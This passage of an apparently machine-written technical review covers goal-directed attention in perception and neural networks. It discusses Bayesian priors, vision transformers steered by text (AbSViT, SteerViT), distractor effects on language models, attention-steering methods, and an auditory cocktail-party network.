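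In the test, the model had to locate either cars or pedestrians in 120 street photographs. It had learned from other photographs which features each kind of object has and where in a scene that kind usually appears. The table gives the AUC (guessing scores 0.5).

| Priors in the model | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None (all options equally likely) | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Features of the target | 0.688 | 0.753 |
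| Usual locations of the target | 0.813 | 0.793 |
| Both | 0.818 | 0.807 |

Most of the improvement came from the location prior, which represents a real expectation, since cars tend to appear on the road. The feature prior is closer to searching for keys without knowing where they are. It helped with pedestrians when used alone, but added very little once the location prior was included.

### Wanting is not expecting

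Some attention experiments manipulate expectation. If an arrow usually points to where a target will appear, an observer has good reason to raise the prior for that place. In other experiments, two patterns always appear and the cue only specifies which one to judge. Whiteley and Sahani (2012), in *Attention in a Bayesian Framework*, point out that the second kind of cue carries no information about what is present, so changing the prior would be a mistake. Chalk, Murray and Seriès (2013), in *Attention as Reward-Driven Optimization of Sensory Processing*, make the same objection to Chikkerur and colleagues, who set the priors by hand without explaining why a new task should change them. Gershman, in *Lecture 6*, part of a Harvard course, also considers priors an incomplete account of attention.

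In the kitchen example, if the keys are on the counter one morning in ten and a fork is there otherwise, the correct probability that the shiny outline is keys is about 5%. Someone who uses a prior of 0.8 because they want the keys will overestimate that probability at 67%. Wanting the keys could justify walking over to check, but it isn't evidence that they are there.

The best decision depends on how probable something is multiplied by how much it matters, so doubling either has the same effect. Luo and colleagues' attention intensity combines the two in this way. A defender of the prior could therefore answer that probability and relevance are hard to tell apart in behaviour. But experiments that separate them find different effects. In *Dissociable prior influences of signal probability and relevance on visual contrast sensitivity*, Wyart, Nobre and Summerfield had people detect faint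 patterns in noise. Cues to the relevant location mainly improved true detections, apparently by reducing internal noise. Cues that a pattern was likely increased false alarms, apparently by raising the activity of units tuned to the pattern before any evidence arrived.

The brain also prepares differently for relevant inputs than for probable ones. Peñalver, González-García and colleagues (2024), in *Context-dependent neural preparation for information relevance vs. probability*, scanned 46 people who saw a simple shape and then a face or a name. In some blocks, the shape told people which category to judge, and faces and names were equally likely. In others, the same shape predicted the category correctly 75% of the time, and people judged both categories. Brain activity before the target reflected the cued category in both conditions, but a classifier trained on one condition mostly failed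 on the other, except in part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain.

Two of the critics still use a prior mathematically but justify it differently. Chalk and colleagues propose that the brain learns a single, imperfect model to predict both what it will see and what will earn a reward. If the model can't do both perfectly, it can be worth distorting its predictions about the world to improve those about reward. In their simulation, stimuli were equally likely at all 20 locations, and only the reward depended on the target location. The model still shifted its priors in ways that reproduced several effects of attention on neurons.

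Exact inference about a crowded scene is impossible in practice because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Whiteley and Sahani suggest that the brain simplifies the problem by treating features such as colour and shape as independent. When shown a red cup and a silver key, it registers both colours and both shapes but loses track of which colour belongs to which shape. In their account, attention adds a temporary assumption, such as "red", which makes the simplified calculation correctly favour the cup shape. The assumption acts like a prior in the formula, but it need not be a belief, and the brain could remove it after the calculation.

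Philosophers have had a similar dispute about the theory that the brain does nothing but reduce errors in its predictions, and that attention favours the signals the brain expects to be most reliable. *Attention in the predictive mind* (Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole, 2017) objects that prediction alone doesn't settle which of two superimposed films a person follows. Each film accounts for about half of what the person sees, yet people can follow either one at will. Clark's *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention* replies that this challenge wrongly leaves desire unanalysed. Some supporters of prediction theories regard desires as prior beliefs. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry. That keeps the formula intact, but the theory then needs two kinds of prior to explain why relevance and probability have different effects.

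### From a prior to a signal in each layer

Shi, Darrell and Wang (2023), in *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis*, worked out what a goal in the prior would require of each layer in a network. They begin with sparse reconstruction, which rebuilds an input x from as few templates as possible by minimising

½‖Pu − x‖² + λ‖u‖₁

The columns of P are the templates, and u contains the strength of each. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths and multiplies the total by λ, which penalises using many templates. If each template matches a whole object, minimising this expression selects the objects that best match the input.

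Next, they assume that images arise in stages. The top layer's causes generate a rough version of the layer below, that layer generates the next, and so on down to the pixels. The best strengths u for a middle layer then have to satisfy two demands:

1. The reconstruction Pu should resemble what the layer above generates, which is the top-down signal x_td. This gives the error ½‖Pu − x_td‖².
2. What Pu generates should resemble the activity of the layer below. Expanding this second squared error produces a term that rewards Pu for matching a bottom-up signal, x_bu, which is the lower layer's activity translated into the middle layer's terms.

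Adding the two errors and collecting the terms gives a single reconstruction problem:

½‖Pu − (x_bu + x_td)‖² + λ‖u‖₁ + r(u)

The last term, r(u), penalises large signals to the layer below. Apart from that term, the layer solves the same problem as before, but its input is now the sum of a signal from the image and a signal from the goal. The prior at the top of the network reaches every layer through this goal signal.

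The solution is simple for two templates that don't overlap (orthogonal templates of length 1) if r(u) is left out. Each template's strength is its match to the input minus λ, or zero if the match is below λ. Suppose λ is 0.95 and the goal is to find a dog:

| Image | Top-down signal for dog | Cat input and result | Dog input and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0 | 1.0 → 0.05 | 0.9 → 0 |
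| Cat and dog | 0.6 | 1.0 → 0.05 | 1.5 → 0.55 |
| Cat only | 0.6 | 1.0 → 0.05 | 0.6 → 0 |
| Cat and a slightly dog-like toy | 0.6 | 1.0 → 0.05 | 1.0 → 0.05 |

The signal reverses the outcome when both animals are present, and the threshold prevents a false alarm when there is no dog. As with other additive signals, this protection fails if the signal is too strong. A signal above 0.95 would trigger a dog detection without any evidence of a dog, and the toy causes a false alarm even at 0.6.

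In this example, the cat stays at 0.05, so the goal doesn't suppress it. Overlapping templates inhibit each other, but a signal for the dog then also partly matches the cat. If the templates overlap by half and match the image as well as before, the goal raises the dog from 0 to 0.50 and the cat from 0.05 to 0.10. So the derivation explains why attention boosts a target, but it doesn't guarantee that attention weakens a distractor.

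### A transformer with a goal

To apply this to transformers, Shi and colleagues use an earlier result that self-attention approximately solves a reconstruction problem. The values correspond to the input x, and the queries and keys supply the templates. The derivation adds the top-down signal to the input and leaves the templates alone, so a transformer should add feedback to the values only. Their network, the Analysis-by-Synthesis Vision Transformer (AbSViT), processes an image in four steps:

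1. An ordinary vision transformer processes the image and produces one output token per patch.
2. The network compares each output token with a goal vector, such as an encoded question or the network's own vector for a category. It multiplies the token by their cosine similarity, with negative values set to 0, and by a strength α.
3. A decoder for each layer, which is a single learned matrix, passes these tokens back down.
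4. The transformer processes the image again and adds the returned tokens to the values in every self-attention layer.

If a patch showing the keys has a similarity of 0.8 to the goal and a patch showing the cup has 0.1, the feedback comes mostly from the keys' token. This feedback preserves location, unlike the feedback from the output layer in Konkle and Alvarez's network, which is the same at every location. But step 2, like other spatial weighting, can't separate overlaid objects, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

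The training loss has three parts:

loss = task error + ½ Σ ‖z_ℓ − g_ℓ(z_ℓ₊₁)‖² − log p(z_L | goal)

Here z_ℓ is the output of layer ℓ, g_ℓ is the decoder that predicts it from the layer above, and z_L is the final output. The second part trains the decoders to reconstruct each layer. The third rewards the network when an image's final output matches that image's text better than other images' outputs do. Ordinary classification has no text, so the third part is omitted, and the network learns one goal vector and uses it for every image.

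### What the feedback improved

Shi and colleagues placed AbSViT in a larger system that also has a text encoder and a module that combines text with image. The systems answered questions about photographs and picked the photograph that matched a caption. The added parts let even the ordinary version use the question after it has encoded the image.

| Image encoder | Question accuracy | Correct photograph ranked first |
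|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 67.89% | 42.40% |
| Goal reweights the output, no feedback | 67.87% | 42.52% |
| Feedback without a goal | 67.99% | 42.04% |
| Goal masks the values | 67.53% | 41.89% |
| AbSViT | 68.72% | 45.28% |

The improvements are 0.83 and 2.88 percentage points, but the second pass more than doubles the computation per image, from 17.2 to 38.9 billion operations. Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the improvements, since feedback without a goal also used a second pass and barely helped. The goal also did little when it only reweighted the finished output, which suggests that it has to affect the encoding itself.

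Masking did worse than no top-down attention. In example images, it tended to lose parts of the target object. This seems to conflict with the results from convolutional networks in which multiplying worked better than adding, but Shi and colleagues tested only masks, not gains above 1. They also don't report false alarms.

They also tested variations of the design on a small version of the network that classified ordinary photographs. It reached 74.1% accuracy with feedback to the values only and 73.3% with feedback to the queries and keys as well. On corrupted photographs, its error score rose from 66.7 to 69.0 when they removed the reconstruction loss. Both results favour the design based on the theory. But the network had no changing goal in these tests, so they show that the feedback helps recognition without showing whether it improves selection.

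### Why single-object photographs teach attention poorly

Before the language tasks, AbSViT was trained on ImageNet, whose labelled photographs mostly show one object each. Shi and colleagues found that this training produced only weak top-down attention. Given the goal "bird" and an image of a bird and a dog, the model still highlighted both animals at the standard strength of α = 1.

The training does little to improve the network's selectivity. If a photograph contains only a bird, feedback that strengthens any prominent object works as well as feedback that strengthens birds alone. Training never penalizes the network for letting a distractor through, and the goal vector never changes, so the network learns to separate an object from its background but not to choose between objects.

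Raising α to 10 partly compensates. Suppose the bird and the dog each have a bottom-up activity of 5, and the feedback adds 0.8 for the bird and 0.3 for the dog. The totals are 5.8 and 5.3, so the bird is only 9% stronger. With ten times the feedback, the totals are 13 and 8, and the bird is 63% stronger. With α at 10, the goal shifted the network's answer towards the chosen object in pairs of photographs placed side by side. Shi and colleagues show only examples of this and report no accuracy figures. The selection was still imprecise. When asked what a person was holding, the network highlighted both the person and the dogs in the picture.

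Konkle and Alvarez's network also learned from photographs of single objects, and steering greatly improved its accuracy, so single-object training doesn't rule out effective search. Their network too worked best when the feedback was stronger than in training. Shi and colleagues suggest that training on images with text, or on separate objects within images, would produce stronger attention.

### How much of the theory is in the model?

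AbSViT leaves out the penalty for using many templates, which is the part of the theory that selects among them. Shi and colleagues set λ to 0 because self-attention has no such penalty. In the earlier example with the goal, this would give 1.0 for the cat and 1.5 for the dog, instead of 0.05 and 0.55. The dog would then be only one and a half times as strong as the cat, instead of eleven times. The missing threshold may be another reason the network's attention is weak.

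AbSViT also makes only one feedback pass, so it doesn't search for the most probable causes, which would take many rounds of adjustment. The link between self-attention and reconstruction requires identical query and key matrices, which ordinary transformers don't have. When Shi and colleagues made the layers themselves better at generating the layers below, classification got worse, so they used the reconstruction loss to train only the decoders. If perception depended on synthesis as heavily as the theory implies, better synthesis should have improved classification.

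One result does resemble synthesis. Shi and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from the signals that enter the first layer. The decoder recovered the whole image from the bottom-up signal, nothing recognisable from the top-down signal alone, and only the foreground object from their sum. The feedback had evidently removed much of the background, even though the equation only adds it to the bottom-up signal.

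The evidence therefore supports the theory more as a guide to designing networks than as a description of what the network computes. The theory correctly predicted where to add the feedback and that training the decoders to reconstruct would help, but a network can benefit from both without performing Bayesian inference.

The experiments also don't settle whether a goal is a kind of expectation. The network was trained to match captions to the photographs they describe, so during training the text was good evidence of what the image contained. Separating goals from expectations would require training in which the target object is no more likely to be present than any other.

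## Can a written instruction make a transformer ignore distractors?

A written instruction can make a transformer ignore distractors, but only partly. A short phrase can shift a vision transformer's attention from the main subject of a photograph to a minor object if the network has learned to use such phrases. Language models process the instruction together with the material, but irrelevant passages still make them less accurate. Most remedies recover only some of the lost accuracy, and few select information according to the goal.

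### Why the image usually comes before the question

Most vision-language models encode an image without using the question. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how developers build the models. They first train the image encoder alongside a text encoder on billions of captioned images. Training pulls each image's vector towards its caption's vector, but neither encoder sees the other's input. Developers then discard the text encoder and connect the image encoder to a language model, which receives the finished image tokens together with the question. The language model can therefore use the question only to select from the information that the image encoder has kept.

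One advantage is that the model can encode a photograph once and then answer any number of questions about it. The drawback is that the same encoding has to work for all of them. Even when the question is what a man is leaning on, the encoder processes the bushes and the sky the same way as the fence.

Early fusion feeds the text into the encoder's layers, while late fusion applies it only to the encoder's finished output. Researchers don't always use the terms this way. *Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning* (2024) uses "late fusion" for a network that feeds the question into the top layers of a frozen image encoder.

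### SteerViT

Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, added early fusion to DINOv2, a vision transformer that had learned from images alone. They call the result SteerViT. A frozen language encoder turns a phrase into one vector per token, and a small trainable network converts these vectors to the size the vision transformer uses. New layers in every other block of the transformer then apply cross-attention, in which each image patch supplies a query and the words supply the keys and values:

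new patch = patch + tanh(α) × (weighted sum of the words' values)

Each new layer learns its own α, which starts at 0. Since tanh(0) is 0, the network at first behaves exactly like the original. If training raises α to 0.5, tanh(α) is 0.46, and the patch receives a little under half of the signal from the words. The new parts have 21 million weights, and the rest of the network stays fixed.

Ruthardt and colleagues trained these parts to mark the region that a phrase refers to. The network predicts how much of the described object each patch contains. The training data paired 162,000 images with 2.28 million phrases, or about 14 per image. The correct answer for an image therefore depended on the goal, which was not the case in AbSViT's training on single-object photographs.

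The goal in SteerViT comes from outside the vision network. A given phrase produces the same keys and values for every photograph, and no higher layer sends signals back to a lower one. SteerViT therefore has the goal signal that Luo and colleagues require, but no feedback connections. It processes the image once, whereas AbSViT needs a first pass to produce its feedback.

SteerViT adds the goal signal to the activity instead of multiplying by it. In other networks, addition caused more false alarms because they added the same amount to every image. In SteerViT, each patch's query determines which words it draws on, so a patch showing keys and one showing a cup can receive different additions. But the weights over the words always add up to 1, so even a patch of bare counter has to draw on some of them. The network has to learn to make that harmless, for instance by giving some words values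 close to zero.

### Finding a minor object

To test steering, Ruthardt and colleagues took 100 photographs of each of six kinds of scene, such as kitchens and parks. They used an image-editing model to insert five different objects into each photograph, one at a time, which gave 500 images per kind of scene. For example, given an image of a kitchen with a fruit bowl and a phrase describing the bowl, a network had to pick out another kitchen with a fruit bowl from 495 candidates, encoding every image with that same phrase. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

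DINOv2, which can't use the phrase, was right in only 43.7% of cases because it mostly matched kitchens by their overall appearance. SteerViT was right in 96.0%. When the phrase described the wrong object, SteerViT's accuracy fell by 48.3 points, to about DINOv2's level, so the improvement depended on the goal.

Ruthardt and colleagues also tried late fusion by adding the text vector to the finished output of CLIP and of SigLIP, a similar model. This raised accuracy by just 0.02%, and they concluded that late fusion can't steer a frozen encoder. But this result was almost inevitable, because adding the same vector to every image's output moves all the outputs by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged.

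Late fusion works much better with training. *FLAIR* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a caption as the query in a final attention step that pools the finished image tokens. If the caption mentions a fruit bowl, patches that show the bowl get more weight. An extra token of zeros lets the caption attend to nothing when it doesn't fit the image. FLAIR reached 81.3% on the retrieval test.

Xiao and colleagues also trained FLAIR on captions that didn't match the image. They pooled an image's tokens using another image's caption, then trained the network to give the result a low similarity to that caption. Because the same caption is used for pooling and comparison, the network can detect the mismatch only from the image. In effect, it is trained to search for something that isn't there, which Konkle and Alvarez's network never was.

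Ruthardt and colleagues trained their own version of late fusion, which did even better. The table shows its retrieval accuracy on three encoders. MAE, the weakest of the three, learned by filling in missing parts of images.

| Use of the phrase | DINOv2 | SigLIP | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 38.3% | 21.8% |
| Trained late fusion | 93.3% | 75.4% | 41.0% |
| Early fusion | 96.0% | 91.3% | 74.9% |

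With DINOv2, early fusion added only 2.7 points. DINOv2's final patch tokens evidently still encode the fruit bowl, even though its summary of the whole image mostly leaves it out. Early fusion helps more with weaker encoders and finer distinctions. In a test of recognising one particular object, such as someone's own mug among other mugs, early fusion scored 58.1 and late fusion 36.6 when the phrase described the object in detail. When the phrase was just "mug", they scored 27.9 and 26.5, both below the 29.6 that DINOv2 scored without text. A vague goal can therefore make the network lose details it would otherwise have kept.

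The retrieval test also gives some evidence about false alarms, since 396 of the 495 candidates didn't contain the object. If the phrase had made every kitchen look as if it had a fruit bowl, the network couldn't have picked out the kitchens that did have one. But the evidence is limited, because the test counted only the single best match and the five objects in each scene looked very different. SteerViT also never learned to indicate that an object was missing, because in training the described object was always present and the probabilities over all the patches had to add up to 1.

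SteerViT also improved results on unedited photographs, though its accuracy there was far lower. A harder retrieval test included wrong candidates that showed either the right scene without the object or the object in the wrong scene. SteerViT ranked the correct image first in 25.4% of cases, compared with 9.6% for DINOv2 and 18.7% for a method designed for this test.

### Does steering damage the encoder?

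If the phrase replaced the picture's information in the encoder's output, the network would be easy to steer but useless for anything else. To check for this, Ruthardt and colleagues gave the encoder a general category as the phrase and trained simple classifiers on its output to make finer distinctions, such as between car models. Accuracy fell slightly, from 89.0% to 87.7%, while a score for outlining objects rose from 53.7 to 55.4. Without the tanh gate, classification accuracy was 83.5%.

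Users can also adjust the text's influence after training. When Ruthardt and colleagues multiplied each α by 0.6, average feature quality was slightly higher than in the original DINOv2, and the network remained highly steerable. At the full setting, quality is slightly lower than in the original, so their claim that steering fully preserves it is a little too strong.

### Does the question help with ordinary tasks?

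The benefits are smaller when a language model follows the encoder, because the language model can still select the relevant information. Thirukovalluru and colleagues let image patches attend to the question in every layer of the encoder. Compared with the same models trained equally long without the question in the encoder, average scores on nine benchmarks rose by 1.5 points in a model with one billion weights and by 1.3 points in one with three billion. The smaller model improved most on questions about scanned documents, from 68.6 to 73.9. But the encoder still did well when it received a generic request instead of the actual question, so some of the improvement probably comes from better training rather than selection.

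In *AdaLoop*, Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They used the question to set scales and shifts inside a frozen encoder, much as in FiLM, and ran part of the encoder up to three times. They trained the model on visual puzzles, such as counting shapes and tracing paths through a maze.

| Scales and shifts | One pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 50.9% |
| The same for every question | 57.8% | 60.9% |
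| Set by the question | 60.0% | 64.6% |

The question itself added only 2.2 points in a single pass and 3.7 with repetition. The larger gain, between the first two rows, came from 16 million extra trainable weights. Three passes took an estimated 1.3 times as much computation per answer as one pass. Much larger models can solve many of these puzzles without special training. On a tenth of the same test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 86.1%, writing an average of about 6,100 tokens per answer.

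Text can also be a poor signal for selecting visual features. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes a system that passes features from many encoder layers to a language model through a gate. The gate worked better when it was controlled by the model's current visual state than by text. The proposed explanation is that gating by text discards visual information too early, before the model has determined which information it needs.

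### How much do irrelevant passages harm language models?

A language model has no separate encoder, so an instruction at the start of a prompt can influence how the model processes everything after it. Distractors can still cause errors. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues created GSM-IC, a set of school maths problems with irrelevant sentences added. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) reports their finding that even one such sentence could make a model fail problems it otherwise solved. According to *ENTRAP-VL* (2026), they suggested three remedies: sampling several answers and taking the most common, showing the model solved examples that contain distractors, and telling it to ignore irrelevant information.

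Later benchmarks varied the distractors more systematically. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports that errors increase with the number of distractors, and faster when a problem needs more steps. The distractors affected the arithmetic as well as the choice of steps.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractors to 11 existing tests of reasoning, document search, tool use and other skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, scored 9% lower overall with random documents, 20% lower with unrelated chat histories and 38% lower with hard distractors, which another model had written to resemble the question. A small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scored 81% lower with hard distractors.

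These overall scores are harmonic means, so a single very low result pulls them down sharply. With ordinary averages, the last two losses are 29% and 45%. For the small model, most of the difference between the two kinds of average comes from one tool-use test, on which its score fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The losses also varied greatly between tests. Hard distractors lowered Gemini's score from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition maths, but from 84% to 33% on questions that require combining several documents.

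Newer models do well with long inputs until the task becomes difficult. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) describes this pattern in models including GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6, although it concerns difficulty in general, not just distractors. Average accuracy can also hide some of the harm distractors do, a problem *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) raises. If a distractor spoils five correct answers and happens to fix five wrong ones, accuracy doesn't change.

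### Why a few distractors are enough

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, gave models a question, one passage with the answer and filler text, in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They varied how much of the filler consisted of hard distractors, which were passages on the same topic that didn't contain the answer. The first few caused most of the loss in accuracy. In one test, 58% of the total loss occurred when hard distractors rose from none to a tenth of the filler.

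Softmax explains much of this. Suppose an attention head gives a score of 9 to the passage with the answer, 8 to each hard distractor and 1 to each easy one. With 100 distractors and passages of equal length, the answer passage gets these shares of attention:

| Hard distractors | Attention to the answer passage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

The hard distractors take attention from other tokens by enlarging the divisor, as a distractor does in Reynolds and Heeger's normalization model. Gao and colleagues measured an average gap of 5.83 between the scores of hard and easy distractors in the heads that retrieve information. A hard distractor token therefore adds about 340 times as much to the divisor as an easy one.

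One possible remedy is to divide all the scores by 0.9 before the softmax step, which exaggerates the differences between them. In the example with 10 hard distractors, this would raise attention to the answer only from 21% to 23%. In practice, it made accuracy worse, probably because the model had learned to work with the original scores.

Even a sentence on an unrelated subject can interfere. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is". The model's score for "Berlin" fell by 1.1, which cuts its odds against any other answer to a third of their previous value if that answer's score stays the same. They traced part of the loss to a small set of attention heads, which they call intrusion heads, that shifted some of their attention to the irrelevant sentence. This weakened the heads' contribution from the question,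 but the irrelevant sentence did not itself lower the score for "Berlin".

Kukreja and colleagues then blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context when the model produces its answer. If a head had given 40% of its attention to the context, its attention to the other tokens scales up from 60% to 100%, so the question's contribution grows by two thirds. Across four tasks and four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this recovered 57% of the lost accuracy while mostly preserving the benefit of helpful context. The block suppresses distractors, but it isn't goal-directed attention because it doesn't select by relevance. Someone has to specify which tokens are context, and the block is the same for every question.

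### Rewriting the context first

In 2023, Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar proposed System 2 Attention, in which a language model first rewrites the prompt without its irrelevant parts, then answers using only the rewritten version. The goal determines what remains, so this is top-down selection, but it happens between two runs of the model rather than within one.

In System 2 Attention, the model that removes the distractors can also be distracted by them. Lee and colleagues tested three related methods, in which a model refines its prompts, keeps notes or organises its context, and found little improvement. The methods removed only some of the distractors and sometimes discarded information the task needed. None of the three is System 2 Attention, so this is indirect evidence against it.

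Removing text can improve accuracy just by shortening the prompt. When Gao and colleagues cut the input from 131,000 tokens to 47,000, accuracy rose by almost the same amount whether they removed hard distractors or random passages. Which passages they removed mattered only once nearly all the hard distractors were gone. So when a rewriting method improves accuracy, much of the gain may come from the shorter prompt.

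Rewriting text can also introduce mistakes. Wang and colleagues' 2014 digit network avoided a similar problem by using its reconstruction only to mask the original image. The equivalent for text would be to copy the relevant sentences word for word.

### Raising attention to chosen tokens

Attention steering changes the attention weights while the model runs. The user marks some tokens, usually the instruction, and the method increases their share of attention without any retraining. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, compare three versions:

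- **PASTA** multiplies attention to all unmarked tokens by a small factor, such as 0.01, in selected heads, and softmax then rescales the weights.
- **SpotLight** sets a minimum share for the marked tokens in every head. If they fall short, it multiplies their weights by the target share divided by their current share, before rescaling.
- **InstABoost** multiplies the marked tokens' weights by the same factor in every head, before rescaling.

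The table shows the effect on two heads, one that already gives 5% of its attention to the instruction and one that gives it 0.1%.

| Method | Head at 5% | Head at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA, factor 0.01 | 84% | 9% |
| SpotLight, target 20% | 17% | 17% |
| InstABoost, factor 4 | 17% | 0.4% |

InstABoost multiplies each head's attention to the instruction and then renormalizes, so a head that attends little to the instruction continues to do so. SpotLight forces such a head to attend to the instruction, which leaves less attention for whatever it was processing before.

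*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA and reports that it improved LLaMA-7B's accuracy on four tasks by an average of 22% over prompting with examples. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) points out that PASTA must first search for suitable heads by steering them one at a time, which takes a lot of computation. Guardieiro and colleagues tested all three methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The table shows the share of answers that followed the instruction or, for questions, were correct.

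| Task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting an AI persona | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | **92.5%** |
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3% | 82.3% | **92.7%** | 88.0% |
| Avoiding toxicity | **64.0%** | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Answering questions | **62.5%** | 56.0% | 58.0% | **62.5%** |

Steering helped with style but not with answering questions, and too much of it made the model ignore the rest of the prompt. Given an instruction to sound sad and the question "How do you define art?", SpotLight produced only a description of sadness at a target of 40% but still answered the question at 20%. InstABoost stayed on topic even at a factor of 19.

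These tasks didn't include irrelevant passages, so they don't show whether steering suppresses distractors. It may not, because under the formulas, boosting the instruction reduces a head's attention to all other tokens by the same factor. A distractor that received twice as much attention as the answer still does. Later layers might select better indirectly, because the instruction has more influence on their queries.

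Users can instead mark the passage that contains the answer, which does reduce the attention distractors receive. This is top-down attention, like a cue to one quadrant of an image. An outside goal determines which positions count, and the user has already found the right one. The filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues identified work more like a search for lost keys, because the question determines which items they select.

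### Subtracting a second attention map

*Differential Transformer* (2024) changes the attention formula itself. It starts from the observation that ordinary transformers often give only a small share of attention to the correct answer and spread the rest over irrelevant text, which it calls attention noise. Each head therefore computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

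weights = softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ / √d) − λ × softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ / √d)

The model learns λ along with its other weights. Suppose the first set of attention weights gives 0.40 to the answer and 0.30 to each of two distractors, the second gives 0.10 to the answer and 0.45 to each distractor, and λ is 0.6. Subtracting λ times the second set from the first leaves 0.34 for the answer and 0.03 for each distractor. Noise-cancelling headphones work similarly, subtracting a second signal to remove what the two have in common.

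Subtraction only helps if the two sets of attention weights differ in the right way. If they were identical, subtracting would only scale the weights down. *NDT* (2026) disputes the noise-cancelling explanation and suggests that the method helps by letting the two parts specialise in different aspects of the input, so adding them could work too. Differential attention needs no extra parameters, but *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) reports that it takes significantly more computation and memory.

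Ordinary softmax weights are never negative, so a distractor can lose attention only through competition with other tokens. Differential attention can suppress it directly and even give it a negative weight. But the formula has no separate input for a goal, and both sets of queries come from the same tokens as before. Differential attention can therefore sharpen a selection that the instruction has already influenced, but it adds no top-down control of its own.

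### Training with distractors

A model can also learn to ignore distractors through training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a language model of that name, describes a test in which irrelevant documents lowered factual scores by 30% to 40%. After the model was trained on questions with irrelevant documents attached, the drop was 10%.

The training method seems to matter. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on examples that contained distractors, and its score with hard distractors fell from 24.6 to 16.7, apparently because it forgot other skills. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the score to 31.5, and an additional reward for quoting the helpful part of the context raised it to 33.4. The additional reward is useful because a model can answer correctly from memory without finding the relevant passage.

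This kind of training comes closest to teaching goal-directed attention, because the question determines which passage earns the reward. After training, a new question can select a different passage without changing the weights. But a model that learns to ignore everything irrelevant to the question may also omit something important that nobody asked about, as GPT-4o did with the life-threatening findings in Shin's radiology cases.

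## How closely do these models match human attention?

The closest match so far is in hearing. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026), in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, trained a network to pick out one voice from a mixture. The network recognises words about as well as people do and makes mistakes in mostly the same situations, although it was not trained on data about human behaviour. Comparisons in vision are looser, and researchers mostly check whether a network's results change in the same direction as people's.

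### Selecting one voice

The cocktail party problem is the difficulty of following one speaker among several. In the version that Griffith and colleagues used, the network receives two seconds of the target voice alone, then two seconds of the same voice mixed with other sounds. It has to report which of 800 possible words the target voice is saying at the midpoint of the mixture. The voice says different things in the two clips, so the first clip identifies the speaker but not the word.

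The network's first stage is a fixed simulation of the inner ear, which splits the sound at each ear into 40 frequency bands. A convolutional network then processes the result like an image, with time along one side and frequency along the other. Attention works in three steps:

1. The sample passes through the network. At each stage, the network averages every feature's activity over the two seconds, which gives a value m.
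2. A learned function turns each m into a gain, g.
3. The mixture passes through the same network, which now multiplies each feature's activity by its gain.

The function is a sigmoid with an adjustable floor:

g = θ₁ + (1 − θ₁) / (1 + e^(−θ₂(m − θ₃)))

Here θ₁ is the lowest possible gain, θ₂ sets how steeply the gain rises with m, and θ₃ is the value of m at which the gain is halfway between its lowest and highest values. Each stage has its own three numbers, which all its features share, so the gains within a stage differ only because the sample activates some features more than others.

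Suppose the target has a low voice and the distractor a high one. The sample drives a low-pitch feature to 2 and leaves a high-pitch feature at 0. With a floor of 0.1, a slope of 4 and a halfway point of 1, the gains are 0.98 and 0.12. If the mixture drives the low-pitch feature to 2 and the high-pitch feature to 6, multiplying by the gains gives about 2.0 and 0.7.

With a floor between 0 and 1, no gain can exceed 1, so the gains can only suppress features. But the network then normalizes the activity by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so suppressing the features that don't fit the sample strengthens those that do. With just these two features, the normalized values without attention would be −1 for low pitch and 1 for high pitch. With attention, they would be 1 for low pitch and −1 for high pitch. Normalization does the opposite in Reynolds and Heeger's model,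 where it turns a boost to the target into suppression of the distractor.

Lindsay and Miller added gains to a network that had already learned its task, whereas Griffith and colleagues trained the gain functions together with all the other weights, on 3.97 million examples. The speech came from the Common Voice dataset and the other sounds from AudioSet. The researchers placed these sounds in 1,800 simulated rooms and reproduced the differences a real head causes in the sound reaching each ear. Each mixture had one to six distractors, and the target ranged from 10 decibels quieter to 10 decibels louder than the distractors. In half the examples, the distractors were in the same place as the target, so the network couldn't rely on location alone.

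The researchers averaged results over ten networks so that their findings didn't depend on one design. The networks had 7 to 10 convolutional layers and filters of various sizes. They were the ten best at recognising words out of 13 designs taken from earlier models of word recognition and sound localisation. The researchers didn't consider similarity to people when choosing them, although they had first tried the experiments on one design and found that it matched people well.

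### Agreement with listeners

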